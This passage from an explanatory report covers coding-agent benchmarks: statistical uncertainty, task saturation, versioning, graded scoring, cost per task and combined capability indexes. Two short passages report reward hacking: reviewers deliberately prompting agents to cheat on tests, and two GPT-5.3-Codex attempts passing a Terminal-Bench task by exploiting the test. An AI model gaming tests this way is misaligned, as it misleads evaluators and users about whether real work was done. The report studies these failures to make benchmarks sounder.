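For 19 agents, a rank correlation of 0.958 means that the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved by one or two places. Strong agents stayed ahead of weak ones, but many agents with adjacent ranks may have swapped places.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 was fairer than 2.0 but left the leading agents little room to improve. Every task was now solvable by at least one agent, and the two best entries on its leaderboard that summer scored 83.4% and 83.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% in September.

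By then the team had already replaced the whole set. Terminal-Bench 3.0, released in July, had 74 new tasks, and the best model solved only 34% of them. The team published results for six models on both versions:

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
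| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0. Wang's rule of thumb is that a lead should be about twice the standard error of one score, which is 8 to 9 points on version 2.1 and 10 to 11 on version 3.0. The harder tasks in version 3.0 therefore made an inconclusive lead fairly convincing, even though there were fewer of them. They did not separate the top two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, which were 0.6 points apart.

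New tasks have faults of their own, even after thorough checking. Justin Bauer of Snorkel AI, who reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, describes the checks a task has to pass before release. The reference solution must get full marks, and doing nothing must get zero. Reviewers read records of agents' attempts to see whether failures come from the difficulty of the work or from unclear instructions. They also tell agents to cheat, to find out whether cheating can pass the tests. Bauer still found a few tasks after these checks that no agent could solve under the stated conditions, because the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions or the time limit was too short.

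Version 4.0 followed in August. Terminal-Bench fixed 19 tasks, gave agents eight hours for every task, and adjusted the memory and processing power using Anthropic's method. It also removed eight tasks, two for each of these reasons:

- Every current model solved the task.
- Models refused to do the task.
- A solution had appeared in public.
- The team could not resolve a fault or a compatibility problem.

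The team counts a task as saturated only if every model size in the latest generation of every model family solves it on all five attempts. This rule is strict enough that a task would probably stay in the benchmark even if ten models each solved it 95% of the time, because the chance of all 50 attempts succeeding would be only 8%. As on SWE-bench Verified, deleting solved tasks saves money but doesn't make the leading models easier to tell apart.

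Maintaining a benchmark can change which model leads. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8%, but on version 4.0 Fable 5 led by 44.5% to 37.3%, according to Snorkel AI's copy of the leaderboard. The longer time limit, the repairs and the removal of refused tasks may all have helped Fable 5, and so may luck or a different effort setting. With so few tasks, neither lead is statistically significant.

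### Version numbers that say what to do with old results

Because every release can change the scores, Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show which old results are still usable:

- **Rerun.** The first number goes up when the team changes something the agent works with, such as the instructions, the tools or the memory limit. Old attempts no longer count.
- **Regrade.** The second number goes up when only the grading changes, for example because a test was too strict. Testers can keep the old attempts and grade them again.
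- **Reuse.** The third number goes up for changes that don't affect scores, such as better documentation.

Since version 3.0, the software has saved the files an agent produces and run the tests on them in a separate container, which makes regrading possible. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* already uses version 4.1, which has the same number of tasks as 4.0. Under the numbering rule, a tester with stored attempts from 4.0 could get a 4.1 score without running any model.

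Version 2.1 predates the rule. It changed some instructions and resource limits, which would require a new first number under the current system.

Full reruns are expensive. The version 4.0 leaderboard lists costs for 22 of its 23 entries. These range from about $100 for GPT-6 Luna to $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5 and total roughly $80,000. OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI help pay for these runs, so the benchmark partly depends on companies whose models it ranks.

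### Harder tasks written by experts

Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0* on 27 October 2026. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. An agent's grade depends on whether a maintainer could merge its change, so passing the tests is not enough.

A solution that fails any *blocking criterion* scores zero. Other solutions receive a weighted score on several criteria. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these criteria cover whether the code works, builds cleanly, follows the project's conventions, and avoids breaking anything else.

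FrontierCode's instructions are deliberately incomplete. For example, a user may report a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug, and a good agent is supposed to find and fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a faster version of a software library and states exactly which functions to include and how much faster it must be. Incomplete instructions are closer to how people really ask for help, but they risk repeating a fault of SWE-bench Verified, whose tests often required things that the description left out. Leaving out a requirement is fair if a competent programmer could have inferred it, which is a matter of judgement.

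Cognition checked its FrontierCode benchmark extensively. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix that the project originally merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in the original. This should also make memorizing the original fix less useful. *Introducing FrontierCode* reported that the first version's grading accepted wrong work 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro's.

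Cognition also published scores for eight models on versions 1.1 and 2.0:

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
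| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The range grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. A 14.2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 makes up about half of the new range, and the other models next to each other in the ranking are 0.4 to 4.6 points apart. The new version therefore separates the two leading models from the rest much better than it ranks the models within either group. The stricter grading may also have widened the range, because tasks now have 43% more blocking criteria and more solutions may score zero.

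Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points. Artificial Analysis runs 132 tasks in its version of the benchmark. If Cognition used the same number, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points for a score of 45.5%, so a lead would have to be about 8.5 points to count under Wang's rule of thumb. The formula assumes that every task is either passed or failed, and partial credit makes the error somewhat smaller. But even if the error were half as large, a lead of 2.7 points could easily be chance. The gap of 14.2 points is too large to be easily explained by chance.

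Cognition would need about 2,700 tasks to detect a 2.7-point gap with 80% power. Writing them at 40 hours each would take more than 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

Grading for quality can add another source of chance, because a language model judge may grade the same solution differently each time. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, announced two changes that address this in a benchmark of senior-level engineering tasks. A panel of models now judges the solutions, and each model under test gets three attempts per task. The leaderboard shows how many tasks a model solves at least once and how many it solves every time.

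### Private code

If nobody outside a company has seen its code, a model can't have learned the fixes from public sources. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks that use code licensed from real companies. In one, a billing system issues every invoice without tax, and the agent must make it charge the right tax for each business and customer. Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and scaffold eight times on each task, or 640 attempts in total.

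Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code came first with 38.8% (31 of 80 attempts), followed by GPT-6 Astra in Codex with 33.8% (27 of 80). But the 80 attempts cover only ten tasks. The standard error of the top score is 15.4 points if the agent always gets the same result on a given task, and 5.4 points if all ten tasks are equally hard for it. The actual error is between these figures, and a 5-point lead is inconclusive even at the lower figure.

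Outsiders can read the full instructions for the billing task, the list of outside services that the tasks use, and the scaffold behind each score, but they can't inspect the code or try the tasks. Specific Labs says that every behaviour its tests require is either stated or reasonably discoverable. OpenAI tried to ensure much the same when it selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified, but later found many violations, which it could demonstrate because the tasks were public. Such mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed when the code is private.

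Private code also doesn't stay completely private, because testing a model through its maker's servers means sending that company parts of the code. The benchmark then depends on the company not training on it.

SWE-bench Pro's set of private code from start-ups is larger, with 276 tasks. Deng and colleagues found lower scores there than on the public tasks, and they see this as evidence that unfamiliar code gives a more realistic measure of ability. But the private tasks may just be harder. Claude Opus 4.1's lead over GPT-5 on this set could be due to chance, because the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points.

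### A steady supply of new tasks

Another way to avoid known answers is to use only tasks that are newer than the model. SWE-rebench, from the technology company Nebius, collects recent fixes from GitHub and lets readers choose the period the tasks come from. It highlights a result in red if any of the tasks are older than the model's release.

This makes the current set small. In the spring of 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) ranked systems on 57 problems from February. The top twenty scored between 58.0% and 65.3%, a range of 7.3 points. The site listed a standard error of 0.66 points for the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, but this seems to include only the variation between runs. The choice of 57 problems adds far more uncertainty, with a standard error of 6.3 points by the usual formula. Almost all of the top twenty are therefore within about one standard error of first place.

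Scores from different months are also hard to compare. On SWE-rebench in January, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 43.8% and Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9%. On the February problems they scored 57.4% and 58.5%, which reversed their order. In the meantime, SWE-rebench had removed a limit of 80 steps and begun telling agents the names of functions that the tests call. The published scores don't show how much of the rise came from these changes and how much from easier problems.

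According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the next update was larger, with 110 Python tasks from March, April and part of May, and the organisers plan to keep publishing larger batches instead of small monthly ones. Andriushchenko (2026) reported in *SWE-rebench leaderboard* that the collection had grown to 860 tasks by June. However, a new model may have seen the answers to most of these, so only the latest tasks are fresh for it. At about 44 tasks a month, collecting the 2,100 tasks needed to detect a typical 2-point gap would take four years.

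Microsoft researchers started SWE-bench-Live for similar reasons. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) criticised the original SWE-bench for never having added tasks since its release. In September 2025, the Microsoft team promised 50 new Python tasks a month. Six months later, the project's data page still advertised monthly updates, but the Python set had not changed since 18 September. The team had moved on to other programming languages and to tasks for Windows.

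The new multi-language set has 1,077 tasks. In *RepoLaunch*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) say they sampled fixes from only six months between July 2025 and August 2026 because time and resources were limited. An automated system builds each project and runs its tests, and most candidates are eliminated during this process. Of 2,200 candidates in C and C++, 997 had an adequate description, 822 could be built, 710 produced usable test results, and 253 had tests that failed before the fix and passed after it.

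Microsoft warns that some new tasks also stop working over time. It advises testers to run the reference solutions three times and leave out any task whose solution fails. Testers may then report a score on the remaining tasks, so two testers who follow this advice can report scores on different sets of tasks.

Adding new tasks does not keep a benchmark difficult. LiveCodeBench gathers new problems from programming contests, but models now solve most of them. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) shows three models between 89.5% and 90.5% on 1 September, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) uses new, harder problems from international contests, which means it again needs experts, in this case a team of medallists who classify the problems.

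### Few careful tasks or many doubtful ones

The table below shows the standard error for a score of 50%, with one attempt per task, and the lead that Wang's rule of thumb would require:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Standard error (points) | Lead needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-SWE | 10 | 15.8 | 31 |
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 | 57 | 6.6 | 13 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 4.1 | 66 | 6.2 | 12 |
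| SWE-rebench, March–May 2026 | 110 | 4.8 | 9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (Artificial Analysis) | 132 | 4.4 | 9 |
| SWE-bench-Live, multi-language | 1,077 | 1.5 | 3 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) is so much larger because people do not check its tasks individually. It started with about 580,000 candidate tasks in 20 programming languages. An agent worked out how to install each project, and the system ran the tests with and without the fix. The system repeated the tests three times and dropped any task whose results differed between repeats. Three language models then judged the remaining tasks, and a task stayed only if all three found its description clear enough.

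Running a benchmark of this size would be affordable for a large laboratory. At the $1.12 per problem that SWE-rebench reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a full pass would cost about $36,000. But a larger number of tasks reduces only the error from chance. If faulty tests help some agents more than others, that distortion remains. With *b* for its typical size, the total error of a score is roughly

total error = √( s(1 − s) / n + b² )

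Dong and colleagues found a spread of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified. If *b* is that large, the total error for a score of 50% on 32,079 tasks is still 2 points. A benchmark with no faults would have the same error with about 625 tasks, or about half as many in a paired comparison, where chance matters less.

By this estimate, 132 perfect tasks rank systems less accurately than thousands of doubtful ones. But the doubtful tasks can never show whether a lead of a point or two is real, and automatic checks may leave more faults than the human review of Verified did. The doubtful tasks also omit much of what FrontierCode is meant to measure, such as whether a maintainer would accept the code. Badertdinov and colleagues released their collection mainly to train coding agents, so future models may well have been trained on it.

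### Commercial interests

Several of these benchmarks come from companies that sell coding products or training data. Cognition sells the coding agent Devin, and Microsoft sells GitHub Copilot. Snorkel AI, which helps fund and review Terminal-Bench, sells datasets for AI developers, including Terminal-Bench+. Cursor and Datacurve have similar commercial interests in CursorBench and DeepSWE.

A company that sells an agent knows from experience where models fail, which helps it write realistic tasks. It can also favour its own product, even unintentionally, by choosing the kind of work the product does well. Independent testing is the best protection against this bias. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode itself, while Epoch AI copies its FrontierCode 1.1 results from Cognition's leaderboard, so a match between Epoch AI's and Cognition's numbers isn't independent confirmation.

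### How long a replacement lasts

The best reported score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, and newer replacements have not lasted much longer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 appeared in November 2025, and its makers replaced its tasks the following July. Cognition released FrontierCode 1.0 in June 2026 and version 2.0 in October. Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index and has already removed DeepSWE.

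Terminal-Bench 4.0 may follow a similar course. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 53.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 64.8%. If the best score kept rising by 5 or 6 points a month, it would pass 90% in early 2027. On FrontierCode 2.0, the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the best score from 45.5% to 49.1% within two weeks.

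## Graded scores, cost and combined indexes

New, harder tasks separate the leading systems for a few months at a time, but evaluators can also learn more from the tasks they already have. Most coding benchmarks score each attempt as a pass or a fail, so a solution that barely passes counts as much as an excellent one. A graded score distinguishes the two. Evaluators can also report what each attempt cost, or combine several benchmarks into one index.

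### Measurements that the tests discard

The Terminal-Bench 2.0 task query-optimize asks the agent to speed up a slow database query. The test runs the agent's query, measures how long it takes, and passes it if the time is below a threshold, but nobody sees the measured time afterwards. Dong and colleagues argue that measurements like this could still separate agents that tie on pass/fail scores.

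They tried the idea on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the best score instead of looking for one correct answer. They took published results for 145 models, scored them in four ways, and counted how many tiers the top ten formed:

| Scoring rule | Tiers among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Contest score (the official rule) | 3 |
| Pass if the program does at least as well as the median human entrant | 1 |
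| Partial credit up to the median human, and none beyond | 1 |
| Graded score with credit beyond the median human | 3 |

Under the pass/fail rule, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, so their results were almost indistinguishable. Yet nearly half of all attempts had beaten the median human, many presumably by different margins. Partial credit below the pass mark did not help because the leaders were already above it. When the researchers resampled the 40 contests, pass/fail grading produced a single tier every time, while the graded score produced at least two tiers 99.6% of the time. The third tier is less certain with so few contests.

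### Why a higher pass mark is not enough

The usual response to a crowded leaderboard is to make passing harder. ALE-Bench allows a direct test of this, because a contest score can be compared with any pass mark. Dong and colleagues split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later:

| Scoring rule | Tiers, earlier top ten | Tiers, later top ten | Earlier models with zero on every task |
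|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass mark chosen to separate the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Six pass marks per task | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

When the pass mark was matching the contest winner, scores separated the newest leaders, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones scored zero on every task. A single pass mark is informative only about models whose ability is close to it. Several pass marks on each task cover a wider range of ability, and a graded score works like a very large number of pass marks.

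The experiment kept the tasks fixed, so it doesn't show that new benchmark versions are useless. Terminal-Bench 3.0 brought new tasks as well as harder ones, and it widened some of the gaps between models. The researchers also had to estimate the release dates of 63 of the later models. When they used only the 32 whose dates they could verify, the graded score still produced three tiers and the median-human rule still produced one.

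### How the graded score works

The score compares a solution with two fixed points:

score = log(*J* / *J*<sub>base</sub>) / log(*J*<sub>ref</sub> / *J*<sub>base</sub>)

Here *J* is the measured quantity, such as a running time. *J*<sub>base</sub> is its value for a weak starting solution, and *J*<sub>ref</sub> is its value for a strong reference solution. Negative results become 0 and results above 3 become 3. A solution that fails the correctness checks gets 0. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

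Suppose that a query originally takes 100 seconds, the reference solution takes 25 seconds, and the test accepts anything below 40 seconds:

| Running time | Pass or fail | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds | fail | 0 |
| 35 seconds | pass | 0.76 |
| 25 seconds | pass | 1 |
| 6.25 seconds | pass | 2 |
| 1 second | pass | 3 (3.32 before the cap) |

An agent that reaches 35 seconds ties with one that reaches 6.25 seconds under pass/fail grading. The graded score gives them 0.76 and 2.

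The logarithm follows from two requirements. First, the score should not depend on the unit, such as seconds or minutes, so only the ratio *x* = *J* / *J*<sub>base</sub> can matter. Second, credit should add up, so an agent that makes a program twice as fast and then three times as fast again should get the same credit as one that makes it six times as fast in a single step. This means that *f*(*xy*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), and the only continuous functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Dividing by log(*J*<sub>ref</sub> / *J*<sub>base</sub>) gives the reference solution a score of 1.

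A linear scale works less well than a logarithmic one. In the example, cutting the query time from 6.25 seconds to 1 second would add only 0.07 to a linear score, although the query becomes six times as fast. Contest scores can grow without limit, so a few tasks can dominate a linear score. Scores on one ALE-Bench problem differed by a factor of about 10,000, and 5% of the tasks supplied 79% of the linear score, compared with 11% of the logarithmic score.

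The cap keeps weak reference solutions from inflating scores. On one task in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark for making real software faster, the expert's version was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without a cap, an agent that doubled the original speed would score 693 on that task. Dong and colleagues would also exclude such tasks, and they call the cap's value of 3 a convention. On ALE-Bench, raising, lowering or removing the cap hardly changed how well the ranking agreed with the contest's own ratings.

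### The Terminal-Bench experiment and its limits

Dong and colleagues then changed the tests of 13 Terminal-Bench tasks to print the measured quantity. They ran four models three times on each task, for 156 attempts. Pass/fail results separated GPT-5.3-Codex from the rest but left Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied.

These three models differed greatly on some tasks. All their attempts at portfolio-optimization passed, but Opus 5 made the program 10.9 times as fast in its median attempt. The other two made it 1.3 times as fast, about the same as the reference solution. On pytorch-model-recovery, the models' median squared errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60, a 38-fold difference.

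The overall ranking improved much less. The printed quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail grading. The extra pair, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a p-value of 0.031, and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only passing attempts. The experiment shows that tied models can produce very different work, but with 13 tasks and three attempts on each, it gives little evidence of which of them is better in general.

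Most coding tasks also have no suitable quantity to measure. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (20%) compare a quantity with a threshold. A sample of 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks contained none, though the true share could be as high as about 10%. Django's username check, for example, either rejects a name ending in a line break or accepts it, so there are no degrees of correctness to score.

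Even when a task has a measurable result, grading by degree helps only if pass/fail scores no longer separate the leading models. The next table covers four benchmarks with suitable data. AlgoTune tasks involve speeding up numerical programs, and MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions.

| Benchmark | Attempts that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
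| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 4 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 | 3 |

On MLE-bench, the graded score did slightly worse because a few extreme results made the averages noisier. SWE-fficiency's official score is already continuous, but it puts all seven tested models in one tier. Failed tasks dominate the type of average it uses, so the averaging method can matter as much as the grading.

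Two attempts by GPT-5.3-Codex passed by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Both stood out in the printed measurements, so these can help catch cheating. But a graded score raises the reward for cheating, since a successful cheat could earn a score of 3 instead of 1.

### Cost per task

Agents with indistinguishable scores can differ greatly in cost. The ten leading agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 form a single tier, but among the six with published token counts, typical token use differs by a factor of 7.3. Dong and colleagues could calculate costs for four of them, and the median cost per attempt ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of the four used the model with the highest price per token.

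Per-token prices are a poor guide to the cost of finished work, because the relative cost of two models can depend on the kind of task. According to Artificial Analysis's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks, Astra used a third of the tokens, so each task cost about the same. On Artificial Analysis's broader Intelligence Index, Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens, and each task cost 75% more.

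Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task from token counts and the provider's list prices, including the discount for input the provider has recently processed. The figure excludes the cost of infrastructure and human supervision, and Artificial Analysis notes that many customers pay for a subscription instead. A cost comparison should also state the date of its prices, because they change. GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and 60% less for recently processed input.

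Cost per attempt favours agents that give up early. Dividing it by the share of tasks solved gives a fairer figure:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of tasks solved

An agent that charges $2.00 per attempt and solves 80% of tasks costs $2.50 per solved task. One that charges $1.50 and solves 50% costs $3.00. Neither figure includes the time a developer loses on a wrong answer.

Dong and colleagues found that cost per accepted solution often separated agents that tied on passes. Among agents using the same scaffold, however, most of the cost difference came from the price per token and the amount of text the model wrote, so it is weak evidence of a difference in ability. They advise against merging cost and quality into one number. Doing so requires an exchange rate between the two, and on ALE-Bench, changing that rate from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring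 pairs. It is safer to show both values and mark the systems that no rival beats on both.

Reporting cost alongside scores is especially useful when models have a reasoning-effort setting. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra an Intelligence Index score of 46 at low effort and 53 at maximum effort, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 47 and 53. At low effort, Fable costs $2.37 per task and Astra costs $0.82. Epoch AI lists each effort level separately when it reports CursorBench scores, along with cost, tokens and number of steps.

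### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Combining results from several benchmarks increases the number of tasks behind a score. Averaging the scores is simplest, but models have often been run on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this by jointly estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it applies the formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope corresponds to a task's discrimination and controls how fast scores rise with capability. The index can still compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

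The fit produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch AI publishes the average and a 90% interval. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so all other values are relative to those two. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of capability.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used an earlier version of the method to fit 179 models to 38 benchmarks. They acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

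Epoch AI therefore also publishes a software version, the SWE-ECI. It keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates the model's capability from software benchmarks alone, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a SWE-ECI of 160 performs on software benchmarks like a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In most generations, Claude models have scored higher on the SWE-ECI than on the general ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026).

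The Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis is much simpler. It runs every agent three times on three benchmarks and gives each benchmark a third of the weight. The third component, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, consists of questions about how a codebase works. Because the benchmarks differ in size, a single task counts for more in some than in others:

| Component | Tasks | Effect of one task (index points) |
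|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 0.51 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | 0.27 |

A lead of 2 index points could come from four more tasks on Terminal-Bench or eight on FrontierCode. Each entry is an agent that combines a model with a harness, usually Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's. Safety refusals can also create a gap of this size, since an agent can lose up to 2 index points if a provider blocks 2% of its attempts.

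### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI described it as state-of-the-art in software engineering. The combined indexes gave a mixed picture. The ECI values come from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and the other two rows are from Artificial Analysis:

| Index, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
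|---|---|---|
| ECI (general) | 166 | 164 |
| SWE-ECI | 164 | 167 |
| Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 |
| Intelligence Index (general) | 61 | 66 |

Fable 5.1 led by three points on both software measures, although Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode in OpenAI's own launch table. The two general indexes ranked the two models in opposite orders. Astra's Math-ECI of 170 was a record, so mathematics probably accounts for much of its lead on the general ECI.

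Some of these gaps did not last. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 on the ECI by late October. The gain was as large as its September deficit, though Astra still shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI says that new results can shift every value slightly, even for models whose own data have not changed. The 5-point gap on the Intelligence Index also disappeared later, and both models now score 53, after drops of 8 and 13 points. Drops that large without a new model suggest that the index changed.

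The components of the Coding Agent Index change often. Artificial Analysis published eight versions between May and November, so Fable 5.1's early September score of 70 can't be compared with a score from November.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the lead on the ECI in November, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points on the Intelligence Index but none on the Coding Agent Index.

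The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index. Its score on one component, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, fell by 14 points because it left out key facts more often. An answer on that benchmark has to meet every criterion, about ten per question, so one missing fact can turn a pass into a fail. The index averages three benchmarks, so a 14-point drop on one lowers it by 4.7 points, and the other two scores must have risen by about 5 points combined. Sol had become much worse at one kind of task and a little better at the others, which the small drop in the index doesn't show.

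### What a gap of two index points means

A two-point rise in ECI corresponds to different gains on different benchmarks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21. For a model that scores 50% on both, two more ECI points raise the expected score to 54% on WeirdML and 60% on ARC-AGI. For a model that scores 90% on both, they raise it to 91% on WeirdML and 93% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so two points represent about seven weeks of progress.

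The uncertainty is larger than that. Epoch AI lists these values for some of the leading models of summer 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

With intervals this wide, a model that leads by two ECI points would have roughly a 77% chance of actually being more capable if the errors were independent. That is well short of the usual standard of proof. The errors are not fully independent, because all the models' scores depend on the same estimates of difficulty and slope. If those shared errors largely cancel in a comparison, the true chance is somewhat higher. Epoch AI could calculate it directly from its fit.

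Epoch AI calculates intervals for the SWE-ECI by repeatedly drawing random samples from each model's benchmark results. It accepts models with only two software benchmarks. For these models, a sample can contain only the first result twice, the second twice, or one of each, so the interval is very rough.

The methodology of the Coding Agent Index gives no margin of error, but the usual formula provides an estimate:

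standard error = ⅓ × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + SE₃²)

For scores near 50%, the components have standard errors of about 4.4, 6.2 and 4.5 points, which gives the index a standard error of about 2.9. Making three attempts per task reduces this a little. By Wang's rule of thumb, a lead would have to be 5 or 6 index points to be distinguishable from chance. The September version had about the same number of tasks, so Fable 5.1's 3-point lead over Astra was inconclusive. Equal weighting also makes the index somewhat less precise, since the smallest and noisiest benchmark counts as much as the others.

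### Whether faults cancel out

Averaging reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. Suppose that the faults of each benchmark help or hurt a given model by a typical amount *b*, independently of the other benchmarks, and that a further amount *c* is common to all of them. With *k* benchmarks, the error from faults is

error = √(*b*²/*k* + *c*²)

If *b* is 2 points, as it seems to be on SWE-bench Verified, and *c* is zero, combining three benchmarks reduces the error to 1.2 points. If *c* is 1 point instead, the error is 1.5 points, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring it below 1 point.

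Some faults do no harm. A broken test that lowers every model's score equally makes the benchmark look more difficult in the ECI and leaves the order of the models alone. Faults that favour particular models are a problem, and several could easily recur across benchmarks:

- A laboratory may tune its models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of openly available models do this more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.
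- Developers can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI counters this by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.
- The same model may have memorized code from many public projects, and several benchmarks draw on such projects.
- The Coding Agent Index uses one OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, as a judge in two of its three components. If the judge prefers a certain style of answer, both scores shift in the same direction.

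The benchmarks in a combined index still need to be checked individually. Of the eight benchmarks that Epoch AI newly examined in October, it judged one sound and three flawed, and it lacked the information to judge the other four.

### Time horizons

The evaluator METR measures ability in time, a more familiar unit. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate, where length is how long the task takes people. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a gain of 2 points would lengthen a 10-hour horizon to about 13 hours.

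Ho and colleagues found that a model's overall capability explained 85% of the variation in its time horizon. Predictions based on SWE-bench Verified scores alone were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon for every model.

A time horizon still depends on passes and fails, and on having tasks of the right length. If a model completes nearly all of the longest tasks, its results give a lower limit on its horizon but no reliable upper limit. Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to time people doing them. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend to a horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Measuring a 17-week horizon directly would require tasks that take a skilled person months.

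## Whether a higher score means better software work

Even if a benchmark gain isn't due to chance, faulty tests or memorized answers, it shows only that more patches passed the tests. In a real project, the maintainers then review the code and decide whether to accept it.

### What maintainers would merge

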